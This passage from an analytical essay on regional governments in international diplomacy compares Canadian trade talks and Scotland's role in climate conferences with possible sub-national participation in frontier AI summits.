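The Canadian trade talks are the best test of whether one admission leads to others. D'Erman (2016), in *Comparative Intergovernmental Politics*, called the provinces' participation an important precedent. Kukucha (2016), in *Provincial/Territorial Governments and the Negotiation of International Trade Agreements*, wrote that Canada had not repeated it and probably would not. Kukucha has been right so far. The provinces were not in the room for the Pacific agreement, and Québec asked for access to the next negotiation but did not get it. One admission can encourage more requests, but a central government can still refuse them.

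A host could also admit only those sub-national governments that have a relevant law, such as one on frontier developers. In November 2023 none would have qualified. By December 2026 California, New York and perhaps Illinois would, which would limit the number of seats but could give the United States four, including the federal government's.

### Seats and independence campaigns

Central governments also worry that nationalist governments may use a place at an international meeting to look like the government of a country. Ivo Duchacek, one of the scholars who gave paradiplomacy its present meaning, called this "protodiplomacy", which he defined in 1986 as activity abroad that adds a more or less separatist message to economic, social and cultural links.

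The fear has affected British planning before. Ahead of the 2021 climate conference in Glasgow, the Cabinet Office reportedly wanted to sideline Nicola Sturgeon in case the event became an "advert" for Scottish independence (Wilson, 2021, *Nicola Sturgeon will play ‘important part’ at COP26 says Alok Sharma*). Sharma, the UK minister in charge of the conference, said that devolved ministers would join the UK delegation, as they always had.

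The worry is reasonable in Scotland's case. The Scottish National Party wants independence, and a photograph of a first minister among heads of government would help it. Nationalist first ministers now lead all three devolved governments, so UK ministers may worry more about the G20 meetings in 2027 than they did about Bletchley.

But this is a poor general reason for exclusion. The UK government left out Wales and Northern Ireland too in 2023, when neither had a government campaigning for independence. A rule that depended on which party was in office would also be hard to defend, because voters can change the party at the next election.

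Exclusion can also help an independence campaign. The refusal in 2023 gave Scottish National Party MPs a grievance to raise in the Commons, and a quiet place in the UK delegation may not have been more useful to them. Lecours even argues that links abroad can reduce the desire for secession, but he is writing about peoples divided by a border, such as the Basques, and the Scots are not divided in this way.

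A place in the national delegation again removes most of the risk, since the minister appears under the national flag, though the minister can still give interviews outside.

### What regions achieved in climate diplomacy

Michael Keating, a scholar of regional government, observes in a paper for the Forum of Federations that regions can rarely challenge national governments directly abroad and have to work around or with them. Sub-national governments have had the most practice at this in climate diplomacy. According to E-International Relations, they can take part in the UN climate conferences through the national delegation or outside it, through their own contacts and coalitions. Many governments use both routes.

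UK and devolved ministers held dedicated meetings about COP26, the climate conference in Glasgow. UK Government's *COP26 Devolved Administrations Ministers Meeting* (2022) records one held after the conference, attended by ministers from Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. There is no sign of an equivalent group for the AI summits.

Outside the UK delegation, Scotland works through coalitions. According to the Scottish Government's *Climate Action Secretary at COP30*, by the 2025 conference in Brazil Scotland was president of Regions4, a network of regional governments, and European co-chair of the Under2 Coalition, which California and the German state of Baden-Württemberg started in 2015.

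These coalitions have won some recognition. The UN climate secretariat accepts local and regional governments as a group of observers, who can make statements but not negotiate. The preamble to the 2015 Paris Agreement recognises the importance of "all levels of government". The Bletchley Declaration has no similar phrase.

Their influence on the substance is harder to establish. In Glasgow, Scotland became the first government in a developed country to pledge money specifically for losses from climate damage. A year later, countries agreed to create a fund for such losses. The Scottish pledge may have made the idea easier for richer countries to accept, but small island states had been pressing for something similar since 1991 and deserve most of the credit.

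Much of the work has little to do with the negotiations. At the 2023 conference in Dubai, Scottish ministers spoke on panels and met a vice-president of the World Bank. The Scottish Government's *COP28* records that they also held a St Andrew's Day reception with produce from 21 food and drink companies. A Holyrood article on the 2022 conference acknowledges that the Scottish Government is not a party to the negotiations.

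The coalitions' main strength is that their members can act on their own. Every region has emissions, and many regional governments control transport, housing or land use. When President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, California, New York and Washington state formed an alliance of states that promised to keep working towards the agreement's goals. They could do so because they had their own power stations and vehicles to regulate.

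A handful of companies build frontier AI models, and most of the world's regions contain none of them. So a hundred regional governments could sign a pledge on how to train these models without affecting anyone who trains them. California is the obvious exception, and it has acted through its own law without needing a coalition.

Much of the relevant information is also secret. Governments publish their emissions, and outsiders can check many of them by satellite, but nobody should publish a test showing how a model could help make a pathogen. This limits what a large, open coalition could usefully discuss. The powers that matter most for frontier AI, such as national security and export controls, lie mostly with central governments, though Congress has so far left US states more room to act than most sub-national governments have.

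A coalition would also have no permanent AI conference to join as an observer, and would have to persuade a new host every time.

The climate model fits AI in public services much better. A regional government can decide how its hospitals test software before buying it, or whether its police may use face recognition, much as it can decide what buses to run. Without needing an invitation from a summit host, a coalition of such governments could compare error rates and complaints and agree on common terms for suppliers.
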